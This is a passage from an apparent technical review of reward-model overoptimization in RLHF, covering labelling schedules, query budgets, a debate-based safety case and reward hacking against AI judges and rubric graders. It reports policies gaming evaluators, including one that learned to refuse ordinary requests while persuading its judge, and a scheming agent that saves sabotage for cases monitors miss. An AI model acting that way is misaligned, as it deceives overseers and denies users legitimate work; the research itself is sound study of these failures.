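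"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested an offline version, which collected all its comparisons at the beginning of training. A program labelled them, always preferring the clip with the higher true reward. The offline version performed poorly. In Pong, its agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The program made no mistakes, so a better overseer could not have prevented this. But this was a hard test of offline labelling, because the labels covered only the behaviour of a policy that had learned almost nothing. A language model writes sensible answers before reinforcement learning begins, so offline labels on its answers should cover more of what it writes later.

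In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) took the reward model from their best run on each of nine games, froze it and trained a new agent against it from scratch. Each reward model had been trained on 6,800 labels collected online, many of them on skilled play. The new agents did not do significantly better than agents trained with online labels in any game, and they did much worse in three (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), where the predicted reward rose dramatically while the true score collapsed.

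With online labels, the researchers saw only temporary exploitation, mostly when the labels were noisy. They found persistent exploitation only after labelling had stopped. Labels collected while one agent trains evidently don't cover everything a second agent might try, so a developer can't assume that a reward model trained on online labels for one policy is safe to reuse for the next.

### Language models

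Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, compared the two schedules on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In the online runs, they refitted the reward model 19 times during policy training. In the offline runs, people judged only the original model's outputs. The table shows, for each task, how often contractors preferred the online policy's text to that of an offline policy trained on the same number of labels.

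| Task | Labels | Online policy preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a story cheerfully | 5,000 | 50% |
| Continuing a story descriptively | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summarizing Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summarizing news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

Offline labels did as well as online labels on the two style tasks. The researchers suggest that this is because the tasks need very little data, and a pretrained model can recognize cheerful writing after a few examples. On summaries, online labels did better, and the offline model's summaries were often inaccurate. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the paper's introduction gives 71% rather than 64% for Reddit posts, and results vary considerably between training runs. For instance, the online policy trained with 60,000 labels beat the one trained with 30,000 on only 40% of Reddit posts.

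Stiennon and colleagues switched to collecting labels in batches for their summarization work, but did not report a controlled comparison of schedules. They did show why a fixed reward model is risky, by training policies to different degrees against an early reward model and asking people to compare the summaries with human-written ones. The summaries improved under light optimization but got worse with more, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

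Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-controlled early comparison. Each week, they had crowd workers compare answers from their latest policies, then used the new comparisons to train new reward models and policies. Crowd workers clearly preferred the resulting assistants to assistants trained on the original data alone, but the newer ones had about 20% more data and better training settings. The researchers therefore trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings and equally large datasets. One dataset held about 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers. The other held about 15,000 of those, 15,000 comparisons of answers that an early reward model had selected from several samples, and 15,000 comparisons of the weekly policies' answers. Crowd workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed dataset.

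This result supports labelling better answers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of labelling the current policy's answers, since a third of the mixture came from selecting among samples without policy training. As in Ziegler and colleagues' comparison, the crowd workers who judged the policies came from the same pool as those who supplied the labels, so a bias common to the pool would have favoured the winner.

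### The gain from relabelling in rounds

A simple calculation shows how much batched labelling could help. According to the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward at distance $d$ is $d(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose that a developer covers the same distance in $k$ equal rounds and fits a fresh reward model at the start of each. If each round obeys the same formula, measured from the policy that began the round, it gains

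$$\frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$$

Since $\log(d/k) = \log d - \log k$, the $k$ rounds together gain

$$d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k$$

The extra term, $b\,d\log k$, is the benefit of relabelling. With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $d = 10$, the totals are:

| Rounds | Total gain, $b = 0.25$ | Total gain, $b = 0.125$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.24 | 7.12 |
| 2 | 5.98 | 7.99 |
| 4 | 7.71 | 8.85 |
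| 8 | 9.44 | 9.72 |

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, which is proportional to $b$. Relabelling therefore adds half as much when a better reward model has halved $b$. In this formula, four rounds with the worse reward model give slightly more than one round with the better one.

The calculation's main assumption is that each new reward model is as good as the first, with the same $a$ and $b$. This is optimistic, because a better policy writes answers that are harder to tell apart. Bai and colleagues' final reward model agreed with people on 74% of comparisons between early models' answers, 70% of those between selected answers and 67% of those between the weekly policies' answers. If $a$ fell by a fifth in each round, four rounds with $b = 0.25$ would give a total gain of 5.09 instead of 7.71. The fourth round would add 0.71, compared with 1.93 for the first.

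The calculation also leaves out the cost of labels. If each reward model needs as many fresh labels as the first, eight rounds cost eight times as much as one. The calculation also assumes that the policy keeps moving in the same direction, so that the distances add up. Finally, the formula breaks down for very short distances, so the benefit can't grow without limit as $k$ increases, even though the formula implies that it does.

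### Four rounds of relabelling

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured overoptimisation over four rounds of labelling and training. They used a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model that supplied all the labels. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and the researchers fitted a new reward model and trained a policy against it. They ran nearly every variant with eight random seeds.

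Relabelling reduced overoptimization. In the first round, gold reward fell below its starting level once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the starting model. By the fourth round, gold reward stayed positive at that distance in every variant that restarted the policy from the original model each round. The gap between proxy and gold reward also narrowed from round to round. But for most variants the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and every variant still showed some overoptimization after four.

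The rounds differed in the number of labels used to train the reward model, as well as in how fresh those labels were. The best variant fitted each reward model to all the labels collected so far, so round four used four times as many as round one. The researchers also tried fitting each reward model to only the latest batch, or to a constant-size sample from all the batches. Both variants improved substantially on the first round, so the number of labels doesn't explain the whole improvement. Averaging the scores of all the reward models from earlier rounds was not significantly better than using the latest one.

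Starting each round from the original model was the most robust choice. Continuing from the previous round's policy, as the $k$-round calculation assumes, did worst. That policy overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, with average gold reward never rising above zero in the third or fourth. Long training had also made its answers less varied, so later rounds had less to reinforce. Starting each round from a point between the original model and the previous policy gave steady improvement, especially with the larger reward model, but had not caught up after four rounds.

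These results don't refute the calculation, which assumes that each round ends with a healthy policy. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in every round, and they emphasize early stopping for developers who don't restart. But relabelling helped in a different way from the one the formula describes. In the best variant, the policy restarted from the beginning each round and trained against a reward model that had been trained on more of the answers produced along the way.

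The experiment probably overstates the benefit of relabelling somewhat. A thousand comparisons is fewer than the roughly 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance, so the first reward model was probably weak and easy to improve. The gold model also made no mistakes, even on heavily optimized answers, which a human overseer would find hardest to judge.

### The case against labelling during training

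Ziegler and colleagues got better summaries with online labels but still decided against fully online labelling. Their system had to collect labels, fit reward models and train the policy all at once, and a bug in any part broke the whole run. They often had to switch back to offline labelling to find the cause. The contractors' quality checks were also too slow, so the reward model might already have learned from a careless labeller's work by the time that person was identified. The researchers recommended collecting labels in batches, which leaves time to check them before use.

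Delay is a bigger problem for scalable oversight because overseers who read critiques or debates work slowly. If 50 experts shared the 50,000 five-minute judgements from the earlier cost example, the work would take about two weeks. A fully online run would have to last at least that long, pausing whenever the labels fell behind. With batches, the policy can train without interruption, but each round needs another training run. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter policy, so four rounds that each restarted from the original model would take about 1,280 GPU-days.

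Labelling during training can also make training less stable, because the reward changes while the policy is learning from it. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues chose reinforcement learning algorithms that cope well with a changing reward. The labels may become less informative as training proceeds, because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers more alike. Bai and colleagues partly countered this by collecting labels on several versions of the policy at once.

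The most serious objection is that the policy can learn the overseers' systematic errors. If the reward model perfectly predicts the overseers' judgments of everything the policy writes, the policy is in effect optimizing against the overseers themselves and will settle on answers they overrate. For example, Ziegler and colleagues' online policy learned to summarize by copying whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Copying kept the summaries accurate in 26 of 30 cases for Reddit and 29 of 30 for news, compared with 6 of 30 for the original model on each task. But the contractors also preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, and Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the contractors were not judging the quality the researchers had in mind. Checking mainly for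 copying would have let the contractors work quickly.

New labels couldn't correct this preference, because it came from the labellers. In a small sample of summaries, two contractors picked the same best summary out of four 46% of the time, while a contractor and a researcher did so 38% of the time. A shared error among the contractors could explain the gap, but so could chance. The possibility of a shared error also casts doubt on the 64% and 65% in the table above. The contractors may have preferred the online policy's summaries partly because that policy had learned their preferences, including their mistakes, more thoroughly.

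Ibarz and colleagues saw a similar effect in games. Their human labellers tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction. The reward model learned this preference, and the agent got stuck repeating fruitless moves, even though labels arrived throughout training. In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, agents trained on human labels did clearly worse than agents trained on labels from the true game score.

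Labelling in batches with a trained, closely supervised group of overseers avoids part of the problem. Stiennon and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for their labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. The labellers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). This works where researchers can recognize a good summary themselves. On tasks they can't judge unaided, they would need scalable oversight to find out whether the labellers share a mistake.

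Better oversight therefore helps more when labels are collected during training, because error from distribution shift cancels less of the improvement. Labelling during training also shows the overseer the answers that optimization has made most persuasive, which unaided judgement is most likely to get wrong.

Developers with a limited budget could combine the schedules. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a large offline dataset followed by small amounts of high-quality human feedback during training as effective for generative models. It adds that sampling from the current policy becomes crucial when the best policy is far from the starting one. In scalable oversight, developers would use ordinary labels for early training and save the $5 judgements for answers the policy writes later. None of the experiments above tested that combination with assisted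 overseers.

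## How often the overseer must be queried

A developer who labels during training still has to decide how many labels to collect and when. This *query budget* can be expressed as a count, such as 50,000 labels, as a fraction of the policy's output (0.5% if the policy writes 10 million answers), or as a rate (five labels per update over 10,000 policy updates). The same budget may be large by one measure and small by another. A reward model can learn a good deal from 50,000 labels, but if the policy starts writing a new kind of answer within 100 updates, only 500 labels arrive in that time.

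### Learning from rare rewards

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, treated scalable oversight as a problem of rare rewards. Their example is a robot that cleans an office. The developers want to know how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but that takes too long to do for every training example, so the robot learns mostly from signals that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible.

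They proposed studying this as *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, but its performance counts on all of them. The rewards it sees may come from a random sample of attempts, or the agent may request rewards for the attempts that would teach it most. Ignoring the other attempts would make learning very slow, so the agent has to use the few true rewards to learn which easily observed signals predict them, and when. Fitting a reward model is one of the methods they list.

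They thought that rare but reliable inspections might also discourage cheating. If a robot hides a mess under the rug, it can no longer use the easily obtained signal to predict the inspection's result, so it has reason not to hide the mess, provided the inspector looks under the rug.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested starting with simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and showing the agent its reward on a random 10% of attempts, then moving on to Atari games. Christiano and colleagues soon trained game-playing agents with human judgements on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. Those tasks had simple rewards, though, so a developer can't use the fraction that worked for Pong to estimate how many judgements of program code to buy.

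### The fourth-power calculation

The law that Aouad and colleagues found for offline labels gives a discouraging answer. With enough optimization, the peak gain in gold reward grows as the square root of $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. To double the gain, a developer must quadruple the logarithm:

$$\sqrt{\log M'} = 2\sqrt{\log M} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad M' = M^4$$

A developer with 1,000 labels would need a trillion to double the gain, which would cost $670 billion at $0.67 per label. Smaller increases cost less but add little to the gain. Going from 1,000 labels to 10,000 raises it by 15%, and going from 100,000 to a million raises it by 10%.

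The trillion is not a reliable estimate, because Aouad and colleagues tested the law between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and their fitted curves included a constant term that the calculation leaves out. The fourth power also applies to the labels relevant to a given prompt. If only one labelled answer in 100 is relevant to each prompt, their upper limit on the gain doubles at about 10 million labels instead of trillions.

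The law assumes that the developer picks the pairs without knowing anything about their quality. Using earlier labels to choose each pair would help only a little in the simplified model. Suppose every answer suits every prompt and the labels are error-free. With $M$ comparisons, a developer who always compares the best answer so far with a new one finds the best of $M+1$ answers, while one who compares every pair finds the best of only about $\sqrt{2M}$. The first method raises the gain by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{2}$, and the gain still grows with $M$ in the same way.

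However, that model treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, so a label on one answer gives no information about the next. A real policy generalizes. After learning that one kind of answer is better, it writes more of that kind, so the next comparisons are between better answers. Labels collected during training could therefore be much more useful than the model implies.

### Querying the most uncertain comparison

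Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested this at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Their method repeats the same steps for each batch of 64 prompts:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt.
2. The reward model estimates, for each pair of answers, the probability that the overseer would prefer one to the other. It makes 100 such estimates, using 100 small output networks on top of one shared language model.
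3. The system sends the overseer the pair on which the 100 estimates vary most, so each prompt gets one label.
4. The 64 new labels update the reward model and its 100 output networks.
5. The policy trains on the updated reward model's preferences, using these prompts and another 64 that get no labels.

Each batch thus produces 2,048 answers, of which the overseer sees 128, or about 6%.

The variance in step 3 shows whether the reward model needs more data or the two answers are just close in quality. If all 100 estimates are 0.5, the model has learned that the answers are equally good, and another label would be random. If half the estimates are 0.1 and half are 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but a label would show which half is right. In one of the paper's examples, where the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive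 sentiment.", while the most informative pair gave different verdicts.

Asghari and colleagues also had to keep training stable, because the performance of earlier online methods collapsed after some number of batches. They did this by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every reinforcement signal.

The new method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance that offline labelling of the starting policy's answers reached with 200,000. At $5 per judgement, that is under $100,000 instead of $1 million. It also shortens the wait that makes online labelling awkward with slow overseers. If 64 experts worked in parallel and took five minutes per judgement, they would produce 20,000 labels in about 26 hours.

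The overseer that supplied these labels was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, not a person. It sampled each choice from Bradley-Terry probabilities, and the same model then scored the final policies. The labels therefore contained random errors but no systematic ones relative to that scoring, so the experiment doesn't show how the method behaves when overseers share a mistake.

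Asghari and colleagues also project that a million online labels would match a billion offline labels. They fitted a curve to each method's win rate against the starting policy and extended both. They had only 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so the offline curve is extended to about 5,000 times as many labels as they had. The reported ratios of offline to online labels, 10 at 20,000 online labels and 1,000 at a million, imply that the offline equivalent grows roughly as the 2.2 power of the number of online labels. If the true power were 1.8, the ratio at a million would be about 230.

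A ratio of label counts also makes an improvement look larger when the offline curve is nearly flat. Under the $\sqrt{\log M}$ law, going from 20,000 offline labels to 200,000 raises the attainable gain by 11%, and going from 200,000 to a billion raises it by 30%. A thousandfold reduction in labels could therefore correspond to a fairly modest improvement in the policy.

### Which comparisons are worth asking for

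Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, showed that a sensible-looking rule for choosing comparisons can waste almost all of them. Many exploration methods are optimistic, meaning they favour answers that might turn out to be very good. Suppose there are three possible answers, one good and two equally bad, and the method measures every answer against the good one. If the first comparison is between the two bad answers, it doesn't show how either compares with the good one, so the method optimistically favours both. It then draws its next pair from the answers it favours and compares the two bad ones again.

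Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, this method stays clearly worse than the best policy for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the ratio of the reward range to the KL penalty's weight $\beta$. At a ratio of 20, this is about 240 million rounds. Always comparing new answers with those of a fixed starting policy can also fail. If the starting policy is poor, it loses nearly every comparison, so the labels don't show which new answers are better.

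Their own method draws one answer from the current policy and one from the previous policy. Each label then tests the latest change, and the standard of comparison improves with the policy. They measure the result by *regret*, the total shortfall from the best policy over $T$ rounds with one query each, and prove that it grows at most in proportion to

$$T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$$

apart from other factors. Dividing by $T$ gives the average shortfall per round. To halve it, a developer needs about four times as many queries when $\beta$ is close to zero and eight times as many when $\beta$ is 1.

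This grows much more slowly than a fourth power because Li and Yan's policy approaches the best of a fixed set of answers, whereas in Aouad and colleagues' model there is always a better answer to find. The theorem covers only a single prompt and assumes Bradley-Terry labels, and the bound above requires a starting policy that doesn't strongly favour answers people dislike. The bound's other factors include powers of the number of possible answers, which for a language model is so large that the bound gives no usable guarantee.

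Asghari and colleagues' rule avoids the problem in the three-answer example because it looks directly for the most uncertain preference. But it doesn't account for how much that preference matters, so it could use a label to rank two poor answers that the policy would soon stop writing.

### Fewer and more expensive labels

A developer who needs a tenth as many labels can spend ten times as much on each. For example, $1 million would buy 200,000 judgements at $5 each or 20,000 at $50 each, and $50 might pay for a long debate or several hours of testing. Buck Shlegeris's essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* suggests that buying fewer, more expensive labels might suit larger models, if they learn more from each label. If these models need far fewer than the roughly 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed, a developer could buy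 a few hundred very careful judgements.

Choosing queries well can also reduce the number of queries needed, and it doesn't depend on larger models. Asghari and colleagues suggest combining their method with AI-assisted feedback such as debate, but they didn't test the combination. The pairs that most need an expensive judgement may also be the ones on which debate works worst.

### When single errors are cheap

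Besides teaching the reward model, queries can limit the damage a policy does while people are using it. Paul Christiano's essay *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) explains when this works. A situation is *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. Developers can then keep training the system on the decisions it faces. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses become large.

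Let $\rho$ be the most that any single decision can cost, $k$ the number of decisions that pass before training catches up, and $T$ the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is to keep the total shortfall from an aligned system within a constant multiple of

$$\rho k \sqrt{T}$$

The average shortfall per decision is then proportional to $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$, so it falls to a tenth when the system makes 100 times as many decisions. The proof assumes that the objective measures the value of every decision correctly and that the training problem is convex, which it isn't for neural networks. Christiano expects a similar result for neural networks but gives only informal reasons.

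In practice, overseers check a sample of decisions. If they check a fraction $f$ of the decisions and each update needs $b$ labels, then at least $b/f$ decisions pass between updates. With 64 labels per update and 1% of decisions checked, at least 6,400 decisions pass between updates. Suppose an error costs at most $10 and the developer can accept $10,000 of damage between updates. To stay within that limit even if every decision is wrong, at most 1,000 decisions can pass between updates, so the overseers must check at least 6.4% of them.

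Measuring the average error takes even fewer queries. If the overseer checks 1,000 randomly chosen answers and finds no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.3%. This bound depends almost entirely on the number of answers checked, so it holds whether the policy wrote a million answers or ten billion. It covers only errors that the overseer can recognize, and it applies only until the policy changes.

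Sampling fails when errors are rare and severe. Suppose one answer in a million deletes a customer's database. Ten million answers would contain about ten such errors, but a random check of 1,000 answers has only a 0.1% chance of including one. A 95% chance would take about 3 million checks, or $15 million at $5 each, and by then the damage has usually happened. Even checking every decision after the fact cannot keep the damage within the limit in the calculation above if one error can cost more than $10,000. The developer has to block dangerous actions before the system takes them.

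Low stakes also don't make poor oversight safe. Christiano points out that things could deteriorate in thousands of small steps, none of which people can understand. Retraining can't stop this if the overseers approve each step.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies the low-stakes argument to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for a limited time, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. A debate evaluates every action, retraining takes place every $k$ steps, and the developers use the paper only if it passes repeated debates.

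The argument compares the agent's error rate with the number of bad actions that successful sabotage would require. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 1%, so about 10 are bad. If errors are independent and sabotage takes 30 bad actions, the chance of at least that many is below one in a million. If sabotage takes only five, the chance is 97%, and reducing that chance to 1% would require an error rate of about 0.13%. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible, because a scheming agent might save its bad actions for cases that the debate can't catch.

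Checking every action would overwhelm human judges, so the plan uses a simulated judge trained to predict their verdicts. This is the amortization problem again, and Buhl and colleagues list the simulation's accuracy as a claim that needs its own evidence. They accept that the argument breaks down in high-stakes settings, where one or two errors could be enough to cause serious harm. Retraining would come too late to stop an agent that behaved well in training and badly afterwards. They suggest checking several candidate actions before the agent takes any, but they are far from confident that this would be enough.

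### Fixed, uncertainty-triggered and drift-triggered queries

Developers can use a query budget at a steady rate on randomly chosen outputs, or save queries for when something suggests the reward model may be wrong. That signal could be disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, or *drift*, meaning the policy has changed by a certain amount since the last labels.

| Schedule | When the overseer judges | What it tends to catch | What it tends to miss |
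|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | At regular intervals, on random outputs | Any error that is common in the current output | Rare errors, and sudden changes between checks |
| Uncertainty | When the reward models disagree | Questions that earlier labels left open | Errors that all the reward models share |
| Drift | When KL divergence since the last labels passes a threshold | New kinds of answer, soon after the policy adopts them | Harmful changes that hardly affect the divergence |

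In the toy case, 28% of the answers at best-of-16 are polished but wrong, so a random sample of 50 would include about 14 of them. But an uncertainty trigger would never send them to the overseer if every reward model overrated polish. The 100 output networks in Asghari and colleagues' reward model could easily share such an error, since they are all built on the same language model.

A drift trigger would work if its threshold were right, but the developer doesn't know in advance where accuracy peaks. At 0.6 nats, the trigger would query the overseer at about best-of-4, where accuracy peaks at 90%. At 2 nats, it would wait until about best-of-19, when accuracy has already fallen to 68%. KL divergence also counts harmless changes, so a low threshold could use many queries on changes of style. The trigger can also miss a dangerous change completely, as in the heavy-tailed example, where the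 policy moved only 0.013 nats.

The experiments cover only part of this comparison. Asghari and colleagues collected one label per prompt, so uncertainty determined which pair the overseer judged but not how often the overseer was queried. They leave the selection of prompts to future work. Their periodic version also followed a fixed schedule, collecting labels on a new policy after every 25,600 comparisons. It did better than offline training, and they report that shorter periods help more but require more retraining.

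Uncertainty and drift triggers also distort estimates of the policy's error rate, because they are designed to pick unusual outputs. A developer who relies on them should still have the best available overseer check a random sample of outputs. At $5 each, 1,000 random checks cost $5,000, or 2% of the $250,000 spent on labels in the earlier example.

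## Training against an AI judge, or with no reward model

A developer could avoid having to decide how often to refresh a reward model by not fitting one. An AI judge can score every answer the policy writes, and DPO needs no scores. If the learned reward model were the only weak point between overseer and policy, training without one should not lead to overoptimization.

| Method | What scores the policy's new answers | What the overseer's labels are for |
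|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | A network fitted to labels | Fitting the network |
| AI judge | A language model | Optional fine-tuning of the judge |
| Rubric grader | A language model that checks written criteria | Nothing, since the criteria replace labels |
| DPO | Nothing | Training the policy |

In their survey, Wang and colleagues doubt this, because every evaluator reduces a complicated goal to a simple score. A valid proof and a fabricated one may receive the same score, and training drifts towards whichever is easier to produce. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an AI judge's score as the sum of the gold reward, a bias and random noise. Under this model, reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias while the gold reward stays flat or falls. Its examples of bias are preferences for long answers,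 flattery and answers that claim to be good.

### What developers use

Published accounts suggest that developers use all four methods. Liu, Yu and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, describe reinforcement learning with a reward model or an AI judge as the main method for tasks whose answers a program can't check (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026). *Rubric Dropout* calls training on rubrics a standard method for the same tasks.

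Earlier sections mentioned the production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus and the users' ratings in GPT-4o's reward signal. The developers of Tulu 3, a family of open models, used their preference data for DPO. These accounts of particular models date from 2025 or earlier and don't show how much each method contributes to a finished model.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu and colleagues tested whether a judge that reasons before it scores makes a better training signal. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores. Some of these smaller judges scored answers immediately. Others wrote out their reasoning first, and most of those had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning before a final stage of reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained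 three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold judge score the results.

These judges were trained on labels, so they are effectively reward models. The labels contained no errors by the gold judge's standard. The table shows how well each judge agrees with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold judge's scores for the trained policies |
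|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge first | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge first | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement on fixed answers did not predict the outcome. Two judges with almost identical agreement (86.0 and 85.9) led to opposite results, and the judge with the highest agreement still led to reward hacking. Among judges that gave a score immediately, larger ones delayed the decline and raised the peak, as larger reward models did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. KL penalties at four strengths did not prevent the decline.

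The rising scores were misleading. Under the reasoning judges, the gold scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. The researchers read 100 answers from one of the policies, a Llama model, and found that it had learned to decline ordinary requests and surround each refusal with text that led the judge to accept the refusal as correct. The gold judge gave these answers high marks, although it was instructed to mark down answers crafted to win a high score. Rewriting the instructions to target this behaviour didn't help.

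The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. It rated the Llama policy's creative writing better than the baseline's about 90% of the time, compared with 85% for Gemini 2.5. On the benchmark's harder prompts, the same policy won only 39% of the time. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, won 91% of the time on creative writing and 86% on the harder prompts, close to the scores of o3, a much stronger model.

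Someone who asked for an essay and got a refusal would rate it very differently than the gold judge did. The policy had learned to give answers that the judge misrates, which is the known risk of using a model as the gold standard. The risk is probably smaller early in training, since the behaviour appeared only after hundreds of steps.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the judges needed access to the gold judge's reasoning, since judges trained without it led to policies that scored badly with the gold judge. They suggest that supervising the reasoning as well as the final score is valuable. The small judges may also have inherited the gold judge's weaknesses along with its standards, so the same policy could fool both. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. GPT-4.1 had not supplied any of the reasoning, though, so different models share at least some of the weaknesses.

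In Raychev and colleagues' experiments with short stories, judges that reasoned usually produced worse policies. The two studies differ in their tasks, gold models and training methods, and together their results give a developer no general reason to prefer either type of judge.

Judges that reason also take a lot of compute. The 8-billion-parameter judge wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning per answer. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run the judge, for about 120 hours (7,680 GPU-hours). Training with a judge that compares pairs of answers took roughly six times as long on the same hardware.

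### Frozen judges on school mathematics

An experimenter can separate the effect of fitting a judge from the effect of optimizing against one by using a judge that nobody has fitted to labels. Wang, whose study of small models supplied one of the correlations above, did this with off-the-shelf models. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The judge read each solution and answered yes or no to whether the final answer was right. The reward was the judge's confidence in "yes", rescaled once before training, and the judge did not change after that.

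The table shows the six pairings that used Qwen2.5 judges. AUC is again the judge's pairwise accuracy, measured before training. Acceptance and accuracy were measured on new problems, at the start of training and after 150 steps.

| Judge | Policy | Initial AUC | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
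| 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

The weakest judge came to accept practically everything, while the policy lost its ability to solve the problems. With the strongest judge, the policy got neither worse nor better. Average accuracy hardly rose in any of the 12 pairings. Most of the accepted wrong answers were fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. In one, every step was right except the last sum, where the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

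Wang defined the depth to which a judge was fooled as the increase in the share of wrong answers it accepted, divided by the largest possible increase. For the smaller policy, the depth was 0.98 with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge and 0.37 with the 7-billion one. The rank correlation of −0.69 with AUC reported earlier is for this measure, and with only 12 pairings its 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14. Judge size predicted depth poorly across model families. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the depth was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

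The control runs with correct answers as the reward show whether the policies could learn at all. The larger policy's gain, reported earlier, was above zero (interval 1.3 to 9.6 points), so the judges caused its lack of progress when it trained against them. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which is not distinguishable from zero, so its flat accuracy can't be attributed to the judges. A longer run might have helped it.

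Accuracy during training was misleading too. The policy's sampled answers became more accurate in 11 of the 12 pairings, but in the four that Wang checked, the policy had mostly just become less random. It gave its most likely answer more often, and that answer was correct no more often than before. A developer who watched only the training samples, even with an answer key, could have mistaken this for progress.

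The study tested whether the judge's quality or its lead over the policy determines how quickly and deeply a policy fools it. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead was fooled 3.5 times sooner, which counts against the lead as the explanation. But with 12 pairings, Wang could not statistically separate the effects of quality and lead. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it came from a different model family, so the study barely tests the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

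The study is also limited by its small models, single task, lack of a KL penalty and two to four runs per pairing. The judges answered without reasoning, and at the start they accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong answers, at a threshold that accepted 80% of correct ones. Wang, the study's only author, discloses that an AI agent ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript under his direction. Still, the study shows a policy exploiting an evaluator that was never fitted to any labels for its task.

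### Grading against written criteria

A developer can also give the judge a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. The judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Each of these judgements is narrower and easier to check than a verdict on the whole answer.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated two ways that training against an AI judge can fail. The grader can misapply the rubric, or the rubric can leave something out. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions with two graders, and compared both graders with a panel of three frontier models from different companies. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader, gpt-oss-120b,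 matched it on 92% of both.

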